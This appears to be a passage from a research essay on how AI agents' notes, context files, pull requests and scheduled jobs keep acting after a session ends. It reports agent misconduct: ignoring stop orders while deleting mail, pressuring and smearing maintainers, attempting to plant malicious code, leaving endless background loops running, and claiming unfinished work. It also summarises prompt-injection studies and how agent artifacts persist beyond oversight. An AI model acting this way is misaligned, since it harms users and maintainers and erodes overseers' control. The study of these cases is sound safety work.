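GPT-4's high score needs some caution because Zverev and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write the items. They also had to use the system prompt and the user's message as stand-ins for instructions and data, although developers train models to obey users too. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that the witness method's raw count can exaggerate how often models obey, because a model may quote a request without following it or produce the witness inside another word. Some of the low scores may therefore be too low. *SecOPD* adds a second stage of checking to address this.

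The scores also roughly show how much a line's position matters. With the best template, GPT-4 carried out 96.6% of the probes among its instructions. It carried out 4.7% of those same probes when they were in the data, or about 4.5% of all items. With the plain prompt, the figures were 83.3% and about 66% of all items. The better prompt made GPT-4 much less likely to obey a line in the data and somewhat more likely to obey a line in the instructions. Good separation protects a session from orders in files it looks up, but it doesn't help against a bad line in a file the harness has already placed among the instructions.

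Zverev and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem and expected new architectures to do so. *ASIDE* (2025), an attempt at such an architecture, uses the same score as its main measure. The best recent comparison across many models, *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), uses a slightly different measure, how often a model follows the source with more authority when sources conflict. It ran 32 model configurations five times each on 2,688 scenarios, some of which had no conflict. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases when a user's request conflicted with it, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6% of cases when an instruction in a tool's output conflicted with that task. Overall scores for individual configurations ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

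Several models were better at resisting instructions to take unauthorized actions than instructions to change the language or facts of a reply. A planted note might therefore be more likely to slant the next sales report than to start a payment. However, these results come from tests that deliberately created conflicts. An ordinary note from an earlier session mostly agrees with what the user wants, so the model has less reason to reject it.

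Models also make the opposite mistake and treat a person's words as part of a file. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 texts to edit, each followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. The models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, turned "I barely slept last night" into a sentence about a sleepless night in the middle of a technical question. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly lower the rate for any model. Putting markers around the pasted text lowered it for 19 of the 20 models. The rate fell from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

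In most models, remarks that suited the text, such as a code comment below a piece of code, got in more often. This suggests that models partly guess the source of a sentence from how it sounds. If a session updates a notes file in this way, the file can end up with claims that nobody decided to add, and a later session cannot tell them from the rest.

### What context files do to coding agents

More than 60,000 public code repositories now contain a context file, such as AGENTS.md, for coding agents to load. Developers write some of these files and agents write others, since several coding products have a command that makes the agent study a repository and produce one. The agent-written files are therefore a common example of notes that an agent writes in one session for use in the next.

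In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested how context files affect coding agents. They gave two sets of Python tasks to four agents, each a different combination of model and coding product. One set had 300 tasks from popular repositories. The other, which the researchers built, had 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written context files averaging 641 words. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with an agent-generated one. For the second set, it also made one attempt at each task with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed the tests.

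Compared with having no file, the generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on average in the first set and 2% in the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files had a much clearer effect on cost, raising it by 20% in one set and 23% in the other because the agents took more steps.

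The agents did act on the files. With a context file, they ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the repository's own tools. They used one tool, a package manager called uv, 1.6 times per task when a context file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times otherwise. Some of that gap may come from differences between repositories, since projects that mention uv probably rely on it. But the comparison between attempts with and without a file also suggests that the files affected the agents' behavior.

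Overviews of the repository were less useful. Many of the files contained one, but agents took about as many steps to reach a relevant file with an overview as without one. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements an agent wouldn't otherwise know.

Agents find and obey auto-loaded files, as expected, but they are not measurably more successful. A note can change much of what a later session does without making it better at its task. This is less certain for other languages. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that the models may already have known enough about Python tools for the files to add little. Newer models may also respond differently.

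### People as readers

People read more slowly than models and are less likely to follow a note's instructions, but they often have powers that an agent lacks. A manager can approve a purchase, change a policy or give an agent access to another database, so a note that persuades her can have a larger effect than one that an agent follows.

A notes file may never reach a reader, but the mail system delivers a message to a particular person. Mira, one of the agents in Bau Lab's account, at first e-mailed everybody in the lab unprompted, until someone told it to stop. The messages reached their readers, who could decide what to do about them.

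Public text has a larger potential audience, but there is no guarantee that anyone will read it. Agents already post on Moltbook, a social network where they write to one another while people look on, and one agent published a blog post about a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib. Agents can also write for one another without being invited to, as on the message board that agents used during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Bau Lab's agents found that Moltbook had a serious spam problem. Posts compete for attention, so if agents wrote ten times as much and people read no more than before, the average post would be a tenth as likely to be read.

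These cases show that agents can reach people, but not how often readers believe an agent's text or act on it. The cases people write about are also likely to be those in which someone reacted.

### Future models that train on the text

A public note may also be read much later, if a developer collects it from the web and includes it in a new model's training data. Training on the note changes the model's weights, which could preserve some of the note's influence after the original file is gone. This depends on a developer training a model on the text, because ordinary use doesn't change the weights.

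This route has more steps than the previous one. The note has to reach a public page, get into the developer's collection and pass the filtering. It must then affect the weights enough to matter, despite the vast amount of other text, and a later prompt has to bring out what the model learned.

There is good evidence that training can supply widely repeated facts. The crow item in the separation test relies on such knowledge, because the word "murder" isn't in the prompt and the model has to know it already. There is also good evidence that training on chosen examples can change how models treat instructions. Zverev and colleagues built a set of 10,000 training examples for this purpose, and further training raised the average separation of seven models from 37.5% to 95.5%. As a side effect, it cut their utility from 67.8% to 50.0%.

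We can infer little about a stray note from either kind of evidence. Many people have written down the word for a group of crows, and Zverev and colleagues chose their training examples and method to produce a particular change. An agent that posts a page online controls neither the examples nor the method. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the agent's note in its data and one without, and compare their behaviour. None of these experiments made that comparison, so the training route is plausible for ideas that appear in very many places but weakly supported for any single note.

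Repetition might make up for the weakness of single notes. If agents wrote the same convention into thousands of public context files, a later model could learn it as normal practice. But the model would learn only a general habit, not a particular agent's goal of keeping a particular set of sales totals correct. An agent also could not rely on repetition to get a specific task done by next month.

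### When the author never runs again

A note can still have readers after the agent that wrote it is retired. The harness loads a file by its name and location, regardless of which model is running. Bau Lab's agents all work from the same kinds of file, though some run on Claude and others on Kimi K2.5. If the company in the example replaced its coding agent with a competitor's, new sessions could still load and follow the old agent's file, and the 73% in the table would hardly change.

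If the company stopped using agents, the chance that such a session arrives would fall to zero, and so would the product. The auto-loaded file would become an ordinary notes file, with roughly a 5% chance that a programmer finds it and acts on it. The note was more likely to be acted on before because new sessions kept loading it, but it could not start those sessions itself.

A note can explain a fault, pass on a plan that somebody else completes, or persuade a manager to change a rule, and that change may last for years. It can't answer questions or try again if the first reader ignores it. A reader who uses judgement may achieve the note's purpose better than by following its exact wording, but may also have a different purpose and throw the note away.

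## Open pull requests and other work awaiting approval

A pull request leaves less to decide than a notes file does, because the change is already written and somebody only has to accept it. The reader of a notes file has to decide what, if anything, to do about it.

Programmers who work on the same program keep its code in a shared repository with one main version. To propose a change, a contributor edits a separate copy, called a branch, and opens a pull request. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting such repositories, a request usually goes through five steps:

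1. GitHub shows every line that the branch adds to or removes from the main version, next to the contributor's description of the change.
2. Automated checks, which GitHub calls workflows, build the changed program and run its tests.
3. Reviewers, who may be people or bots, comment on the change, ask for corrections or approve it.
4. Someone with permission merges the branch into the main version or closes the request without merging it.
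5. The project releases a version that includes the change, and users install it.

At the company in the sales example, the servers load the main version after every merge, so the fix becomes operative within minutes of step 4. The maintainers of a library may publish a release only every few months, and a merged change reaches ordinary users only then. Whoever prepares the release could still refuse the change, but they rarely reread everything that was merged.

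### What an open request already does

Under the removal test, the sales pull request had no effect until somebody approved it. That holds only if opening the request doesn't start anything, but it often starts automated checks, which run the agent's code on a real machine. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), a March announcement, warns that workflows may have access to secrets or to permissions over the repository. If the checks start without anyone approving them, the request is operative while they run. Closing it later doesn't undo anything the code has already sent or changed.

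An open pull request also takes up reviewers' time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies a company that has been committed since mid-2025 to doubling its merged pull requests per engineer. An agent can write the extra code, but it doesn't give reviewers more time to check it.

On a public site, anyone can also copy the proposed code into another program, even if the original project rejects it. Like the demand on reviewers, such copying depends on someone reading the request, so to that extent an open request is still informational.

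### The gates on GitHub

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, takes a task, opens a pull request and asks for a review. According to GitHub's documentation page *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve the pull request. By default, no workflows run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button to allow them. GitHub asks that person to review any changes to workflow files especially carefully, since those files determine what the checks do.

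Both gates depend on settings. If a repository doesn't require approvals, the rule about them has no effect, and the person who set the task can merge the result. By default, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so its workflows need approval to run, but since March 2026 repository administrators have been able to remove that requirement. GitHub's reason is that waiting for approval delays the test results.

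Auto-merge is a further GitHub setting that merges a pull request as soon as it meets every requirement. Someone with write access (permission to change the repository) turns it on for a particular request. Required approvals and checks still apply, but auto-merge removes the final decision to merge, which may be the only human decision in a repository that requires only passing tests. The person may have turned it on before the agent finished the code.

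GitHub also limits who can direct Copilot while a pull request is open. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), the agent makes changes only when someone with write access mentions it in a comment, so other people can discuss the request without directing it.

GitHub wrote these rules for an agent with its own account. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code have no such account. Their pull requests come from the account of the developer who started the agent (Russo, 2026, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*). GitHub doesn't let people approve pull requests opened from their own account, so someone else must still give any required approval. But the checks on a trusted employee's pull request normally start at once, even if an agent wrote the code.

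### Drafts, scheduled posts and unsigned orders

Agents also prepare e-mails, posts and purchases for somebody else to release. These differ in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Prepared work | What makes it operative | If nobody acts | Effects while it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | A merge | It stays open, or a bot closes it | Checks may run, and reviewers may read it |
| Draft e-mail | Somebody sends it | It stays in the drafts folder | None unless somebody opens it |
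| Scheduled post | The clock reaches the set time | It appears in public | None unless somebody opens it |
| Unsigned purchase order | A manager signs it | The supplier delivers nothing | It may tie up part of a budget |

A scheduled post is a pending artifact only if the publishing software also requires approval. Otherwise, it is an operative artifact that takes effect later. If a company forbids its agent to publish but lets it schedule posts, the agent can still publish without approval, just with a delay.

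An approval step also has to be one the agent can't skip. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced an exchange in which a user asked an OpenClaw agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive. The agent began deleting messages and continued while the user repeatedly told it to stop. Because the agent could delete messages, the approval step was only an instruction that it could misread or ignore. Software that only let the agent save a list of suggestions would have enforced the step.

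### How often projects accept agents' requests

In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents made on GitHub up to 22 June 2025. They identified the agents by traces such as account and branch names. To compare agents with people, they used the 7,122 agent requests in repositories with more than 500 stars (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and 6,628 human requests from the same group of repositories. The share still open in the table is what remains after subtracting the accepted and rejected shares.

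| Author | Accepted | Rejected | Still open | Median hours to acceptance | Median hours to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 3.9 | 27.6 |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 2.2 | 93.9 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 17.2 | 4.6 |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 6.9 | 1.8 |

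Projects accepted about 53% of pull requests from all five agents combined, about 24 percentage points below the rate for people. But they accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation requests and 85.7% of Claude Code's, compared with 76.5% of people's. The Claude Code figure is based on only about fourteen requests.

The gap doesn't seem to arise simply because weaker programmers use agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues that compared Claude Code's pull requests with human-written ones from the same developers and projects, and the agent's still did worse.

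*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes an enlarged dataset of 932,791 pull requests up to 1 August 2025, with fuller records for 33,596 of them in repositories with more than 100 stars. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that projects had merged 71.5% of the requests in this subset, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. Codex had the highest merge rate, at 82.6%, and Copilot's was 43.0%.

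The rise from 53% to 71.5% is weak evidence that agents improved over those six weeks. The newer subset includes less popular repositories and, judging by the average, a larger share of requests from Codex. Other studies of AIDev show how much the merge rate depends on which requests are counted. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted only closed requests in repositories with at least 500 stars and found that projects had merged 61% of them. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) counted only closed requests that someone other than their creator had commented on or reviewed, in repositories with certain open licences, and found a merge rate of 68.0% for Copilot. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked only at bug fixes, excluding those from Codex, and found that projects had rejected 46.4% of them.

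All these pull requests date from before August 2025. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the figures are better evidence of how the approval process works than of how reviewers would treat an agent's code today.

### How fast they decide, and what they leave undecided

Russo found that 57.7% of the merges in the newer subset came within six minutes of the request. Combined with Nachuma and Zibran's figures, this means that for every 1,000 agent requests, projects merged about 715 (413 of them within six minutes), closed 216 without merging and left 69 open. Merged requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Merges within two minutes with no recorded review or comment were about three times as common for agents as for people.

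Someone may have read the code even when a request is merged quickly. The developer can read it in the agent's own window before opening the request, and GitHub doesn't record that. Bots also perform some merges, and Russo notes that the records don't show which. In the 2025 sample, human requests lacked an explicit review more often than agent requests did (75.3% compared with 58.2%), partly because bots reviewed the agents' code more often.

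Waiting times also differ widely between projects, and the same code from the same agent may go through in minutes in one and wait for days in another. Russo attributes about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent requests wait to the repository, after accounting for the agent, the change and the repository's observable features. Where waits run to several hours, an agent's request typically takes about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average as it would in an average one, compared with 2.2 times for a person's request.

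Not all open requests are abandoned. In the newer subset, the last merge or closure came less than four hours after the last request, so nobody had had time to decide on the most recent ones. For older requests, *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) reports that contributors often fail to address comments and maintainers often fail to follow up. Many projects use Stale Bot, a program released in 2017, to deal with inactive requests.

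When an agent's pull request stalls in silence, it is often the reviewers who have not responded. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the request, duplicate work, and failed builds or tests. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents stopped responding after human feedback at an overall rate of 3.8%, though one of its summaries gives 10%.

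Unlike a scheduled job, a pull request may need further work from the agent that wrote it. Nachuma and Zibran examined 60 requests, and in all 30 that projects merged, reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent revised its code in response. They partly hand-picked this sample, and a request merged in six minutes probably involved little discussion. But if reviewers ask for changes and nobody runs the agent again, a person has to finish the work or the request will probably fail.

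### Two requests that maintainers refused

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun, which apparently belonged to an OpenClaw agent, opened a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The request responded to an issue about a minor speed improvement, which the maintainers had labelled a good first issue (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post about him and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder". In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent accused him of gatekeeping and of closing the request only because it came from an AI agent.

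In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on volunteers. He had also prepared this issue to teach beginners, and had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than he would have spent writing the code. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-specific, so they wouldn't have merged it anyway.

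It is less clear how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh thought a person might have prompted the attack, or the agent might have been following its personality file, which it could edit. Nobody had claimed the agent at that point, though a later post in his series is titled *The Operator Came Forward*. 404 Media was sceptical of claims about agents' autonomy in general and noted that people had posed as agents on Moltbook.

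Shambaugh's refusal kept the code out, but the agent could publish a blog post without his approval. In a passage Willison quotes, Shambaugh described the post as an influence operation against a "supply chain gatekeeper", meaning a person who controls what code reaches the library's users. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its post. This is an informal count by the person under attack, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers after the pull request had failed.

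A more dangerous case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and pressed a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

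AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is outside tests, or when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Most of the public evidence is AISI's own account, and AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Under a rule that requires approval, the maintainer's consent would have been valid even if the agent had obtained it by pressure or deceit.

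### Whose influence an approved change carries

One could argue that the influence of a merged pull request belongs to the person who approved it, because she could have refused, the project gave her the authority to decide, and the change takes effect because she accepted it. On this view, the pull request is like a letter that an assistant drafts and a manager signs.

This argument applies better to responsibility than to influence. A company can hold the approver responsible for everything she merges, even if she read little of it. But the change's effects depend on its content, and an approver who only says yes or no is choosing between the agent's version and no change. She has more influence if she asks for revisions, because some of the content then comes from her.

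Her influence also depends on what she would have rejected. Suppose a share $h$ of proposed changes is harmful, and a reviewer accepts a share $a_s$ of the sound changes and $a_h$ of the harmful ones. The harmful share among merged changes is

$$h_{\text{merged}} = \frac{h\,a_h}{h\,a_h + (1-h)\,a_s}$$

If 5% of proposed changes are harmful and a reviewer accepts 80% of harmful and sound changes alike, fewer changes are merged, but 5% of them are still harmful. If she accepts 80% of the sound changes but only 20% of the harmful ones, the harmful share falls to 1.3%.

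These two reviewers have overall acceptance rates of 80% and 77%, so a merge rate is weak evidence of review quality. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports merge rates of 81.2% for pull requests with one reviewer and 80.3% for those with several. The figures don't show whether the additional reviewers caught more harmful changes. The work also differed, since single reviewers mostly handled new features and groups mostly handled fixes.

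Many agent pull requests have no independent reviewer. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account had submitted and merged 77.51% of merged agent requests, compared with 57.63% of merged human ones. In these cases, if the agent worked through a developer's account, the person who set the task probably also accepted the result, though an agent with enough access could have merged the request itself. That person has influenced the change from the start but may not know the surrounding code well. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that over 67.5% of requests with an AI co-author came from contributors without prior ownership of the project's code.

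The two refused requests show why it matters who supplied the idea and who understood the code. Shambaugh had found the speed improvement and described the solution before the agent arrived, so merging the request would have changed matplotlib largely as he intended, with the agent writing the code. If the maintainer in the AISI case had given in, they would have approved code without knowing its purpose, and so would not have chosen its hidden effects.

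Approval therefore transfers only part of the agent's influence to the person who approves. In the sales example, suppose the programmer checks that the fix gives the right totals for ordinary sales and merges it, but neither she nor the company has thought about refunds. The decision to correct ordinary sales is now partly hers, but how the program handles refunds still comes from the agent, even if the company holds her responsible for it.

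### After the merge

Once a project has merged a change, the change needs no further approval. The program runs the new code whether or not the agent still exists. The repository's history may name the agent as an author, but the program doesn't use that history when it runs, and nothing connects the code to the session in which the agent wrote it. Other programmers build on the code, and undoing it takes another change.

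Merged agent code seems to last nearly as long as human code but needs more repair. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed both kinds in 182 repositories and found that agent code received more corrective maintenance and introduced more security weaknesses. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, cites a hazard ratio of 1.11 for removal, meaning that surviving agent code was about 11% more likely than surviving human code to be removed at any given time. This difference was not statistically significant. The hazard ratio for corrective maintenance was 1.49.

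Results vary slightly by measure. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* also cites a finding that human commits (saved sets of changes) kept all their added lines more often than any agent's, though the differences were small. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites Kraishan, who counted later changes to the most-changed file of each pull request over 90 days. By that measure, no agent's code needed more rework than people's, although projects reverted Devin's pull requests more often.

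Reviewing agent code before merging it may reduce later repairs. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* found that the maintenance burden from agent code was larger in projects that merged more code without review. This is only a correlation, and projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

Refusing a pull request before it is merged leaves nothing to repair in the main version. If the programmer in the sales example had closed the request on the third day, its code would never have changed a total. Someone could run the agent again to open a new request, but that request would also need approval.

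## Scheduled jobs, services and bots that run without their author

A merged pull request takes effect because the company already runs the program it changes. The nightly job and the web service in the sales example are not part of a program that is already running, so each needs a trigger, a machine to run on, credentials for the data it uses, and someone to pay for it. The trigger is the stored condition that starts the artifact, such as a time of day or a request from another program. The agent wrote the code and set up the trigger. The company provides the machine, the credentials and the money, usually without making a separate decision about any of them.

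### From the end of the session to the first run

On an ordinary server, the nightly job gets from the session to its first run as follows:

1. The agent writes the script that corrects the totals.
2. It saves a database password in a settings file that the script can read.
3. It adds a line to the scheduler's table, giving a time (two o'clock) and the command that starts the script.
4. The session ends. The scheduler was running long before it and has no connection to the harness, so it carries on as before.
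5. At two o'clock the scheduler starts the script, which logs in to the database, corrects the total if necessary and exits.

No part of the job runs again until the next night. The job is two files and one line in a table, and it uses perhaps a few seconds of computing time a day.

The web service has to be ready for a request at any time, so the agent registers it with the server's service manager, which starts the program and restarts it after a crash or reboot. The service stays in memory after the session ends. It might handle its first request without the agent at 8:05 the next morning, when the company's stock-ordering program requests the previous day's total.

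Registering the service takes the agent a few seconds and keeps the program running much longer. If the agent had started the same program from its command line, the program might have stopped when the session ended and would almost certainly have stopped at the next reboot.

### What happens when a part is missing

| What is missing | Nightly job | Web service |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | The script stays on the disk but never starts | The service keeps waiting, but no program asks it for anything |
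| The machine | Nothing runs, and new errors stay in the totals | Requests fail, and the programs that made them report errors |
| The credentials | The script starts every night, and the database refuses it | The service answers with an error message or an old total |
| The payer | The hosting company suspends the server, and the job stops | The service stops at the same moment as the job |

People usually notice a broken web service within minutes, because other programs break with it. They may not notice for months that a nightly job that corrects totals has stopped, since an uncorrected total looks just like a correct one. A mistaken rule in the job is equally hard to notice.

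An artifact that stops working because it has lost a part may work again if that part is restored. If the company changes the database password, the script still starts every night but fails. If a programmer later puts the new password into the settings file while tidying up, the script starts making corrections again, perhaps years after anyone last thought about the rule behind them.

A fixed script costs so little to run that it is easy to forget who pays for it, but a program that calls a model can cost far more. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop. It made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. At roughly $3.33 a call, an account with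 a hard limit of $1,000 would have reached it after about 300 calls, little more than a minute into the loop.

### How long a job can expect to last

The hazard rate of an artifact is the probability per unit of time that it stops working, given that it still works. If each of the four parts fails at a constant rate, independently of the others, the rates add up:

$$h = h_{\text{trigger}} + h_{\text{machine}} + h_{\text{credentials}} + h_{\text{payer}}$$

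The chance that the artifact still works after time $t$ is then $e^{-ht}$, and its expected lifetime is $1/h$. The invented figures below compare a nightly job whose password the company changes about once a year with one whose password never changes.

| | Password changes about yearly | Password never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger lost, per year | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Machine lost, per year | 0.25 | 0.25 |
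| Credentials lost, per year | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Payer lost, per year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total hazard rate, per year | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected lifetime | 8 months | 24 months |
| Still working after 30 days | 88% | 96% |
| Still working after a year | 22% | 61% |

Even the shorter lifetime amounts to about 243 nightly runs, from a script that took the agent five minutes to write.

A longer life isn't always good for the company, because the job's rule can become wrong while the job still runs. Suppose that changes in the business make the rule wrong at a rate $r$ of 0.5 per year and nobody notices. The chance that this happens before the job stops is

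$$\frac{r}{r+h}$$

which is 25% if the password changes and 50% if it doesn't. Once the rule is wrong, the job can still expect to run for another 8 or 24 months. On average, then, a job of the first kind spends two months overwriting totals by a wrong rule, and a job of the second kind spends twelve. Dropping the yearly password change makes the job last three times as long but multiplies the harmful part of its life by six.

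Real hazard rates are seldom constant. If a company changes its passwords every ninety days, the job is safe from that cause for eighty-nine days and then fails on the ninetieth. The causes of failure aren't independent either, since a bankrupt company loses its servers and its ability to pay at the same time. The web service may become safer with age, because as more programs depend on it, more people have a reason to repair it, while nobody has a similar reason to look after the nightly job.

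### Fixed programs and programs that call a model

The nightly script contains every step it will take. An agent can also leave behind a program that calls a language model whenever it is triggered, and such programs vary in how much they let the model decide. A script could have a model classify each refund as a return or a billing error based on its description, accept only those two answers, and use fixed code to handle each class. A scheduler could instead start a whole agent session, with tools, notes and an instruction to keep the sales totals correct. That session could investigate a problem that the first agent never encountered.

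OpenClaw can start such work in two ways. A heartbeat wakes the agent every half hour in its main session. A scheduled job runs at a set time, such as seven every morning or twenty minutes from now, and can open a separate session and send the result to a chosen channel (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). If the agent finds nothing that needs attention at a heartbeat, it returns a fixed code and the software hides the reply. An agent can therefore wake at every heartbeat for days without its owner seeing a message.

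Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has built a hosting service around this pattern. Its documentation page *Long-running agents* describes an agent as existing continuously but running intermittently. A web request, a user's live connection, a call from another program, an incoming e-mail or a stored alarm can wake it. The platform then loads the agent's saved data and passes the event to the agent. After about two minutes without work, the platform removes the agent from memory. The saved data and schedule survive, but running timers, unfinished requests and anything kept only in memory are lost.

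A sleeping agent on this platform uses no computing time. Cloudflare gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active one percent of the time. About 100 of them run at any moment, whereas a company that gave each agent its own conventional server would pay for all 10,000. The saving makes it practical to keep agents for months, but it also removes a reason to delete them, and nobody will notice a forgotten agent from the bill if it adds almost nothing.

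When a model resumes after a long wait, its earlier reasoning is gone. Cloudflare suggests three ways to restore the context: replay the whole conversation, save a short summary before the wait, or keep a structured plan that records the current step. It considers the plan the most robust for long-running agents. The conversation, summary and plan are informational artifacts, while the alarm that restarts the model is operative. The arrangement needs both kinds because the restarted model relies on the saved record to work out what it was doing.

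Fixed code on such a platform can also keep running after it has stopped being useful. In one of Cloudflare's examples, an agent orders a video from another service and then checks whether it is ready. The code waits a minute before the first check, gradually increases the wait to ten minutes, and stops only when the service reports that the job is complete or has failed. If the service kept reporting that the job was in progress, the code would keep checking 144 times a day, without a model to check whether something was wrong. The example is simplified teaching code, but programmers and coding agents copy such examples.

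Another example schedules a daily check every time the agent starts, unless one is already scheduled. This protects the check against accidents, but it also means the daily alarm returns at the next start if someone deletes it and leaves the agent's half-hourly alarm in place.

Unlike fixed scripts, programs that call a model depend on the model's provider, which can suspend their account or withdraw the model. If this risk added 0.5 per year to the hazard rate in the first column of the table, the expected lifetime would fall from eight months to six.

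### When an artifact continues the agent

If a scheduler starts a new session every night, one could describe each session as the original agent continuing, or as a new agent following instructions the old one left. Cloudflare's platform identifies an agent by its name and saved data, so the company could replace the underlying model overnight and still have the same agent. If agents are instead identified by their model's weights, every session of one model is the same agent, including sessions at unrelated companies.

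Neither standard helps much with the persistence argument. For that purpose, what counts is whether the thing that runs next can apply new judgement to the same goal. One way to find out is to imagine a change that the author didn't foresee. Suppose the company starts recording sales in euros:

- The nightly script goes on adding the figures as if nothing had happened.
- The script that asks a model about refunds still sorts them correctly and still gets the totals wrong.
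- A session whose only instruction is to run the script and report crashes has no crash to report. The model might notice the euro signs, but its instructions don't tell it what the totals are for.
- A session with the original goal, the notes and access to the database could change the calculation or ask a manager what to do.

Only the last of these continues the agent in the sense relevant to the persistence argument, even if it runs on a different company's model. The others continue some of the agent's effects. The distinction isn't sharp, because a prompt can carry over part of a goal. For example, an agent asked to keep the reports useful might leave an instruction to keep the totals right, and the nightly session would then maintain the totals but nothing else about the reports.

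Agents' own statements about what is running are poor evidence. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages in a chat channel for those of a second copy of itself. No such copy existed, but Flux concluded that it was one agent in two sessions, or that somebody had duplicated its files, and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. Another agent, Ash, worked out what was happening but didn't step in, and Flux cleared up the confusion itself after about six minutes.

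### Endless scripts in *Agents of Chaos*

The same study records what agents set up when people ask them for repeated work. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues deployed six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own always-on virtual machine, an e-mail account, Discord access and unrestricted use of the command line. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and the organizers encouraged them to try to break things. In one case study, a researcher who didn't own the agents tried to draw them into endless loops.

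The first attempt failed. The researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.

The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check in a file and to watch that file in case the entry went out of date. Each check would change the file that Ash was checking. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Both scripts looped with no stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources, clashes over log files and the difficulty of stopping the processes later. But it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. The case study gives no stop time for either script.

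Ash accurately announced that the setup was complete, whereas agents elsewhere in the study claimed to have finished work they hadn't done. But an owner who read only the announcement wouldn't have learned that a chat request had led to two permanent processes on the server.

In a later attempt, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. The two agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Shapira and colleagues give very different lengths for this exchange in the two versions of their paper. In the first, it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and the owner eventually stepped in. In the revised version, which links to dated logs, it lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents shut down their own relay jobs.

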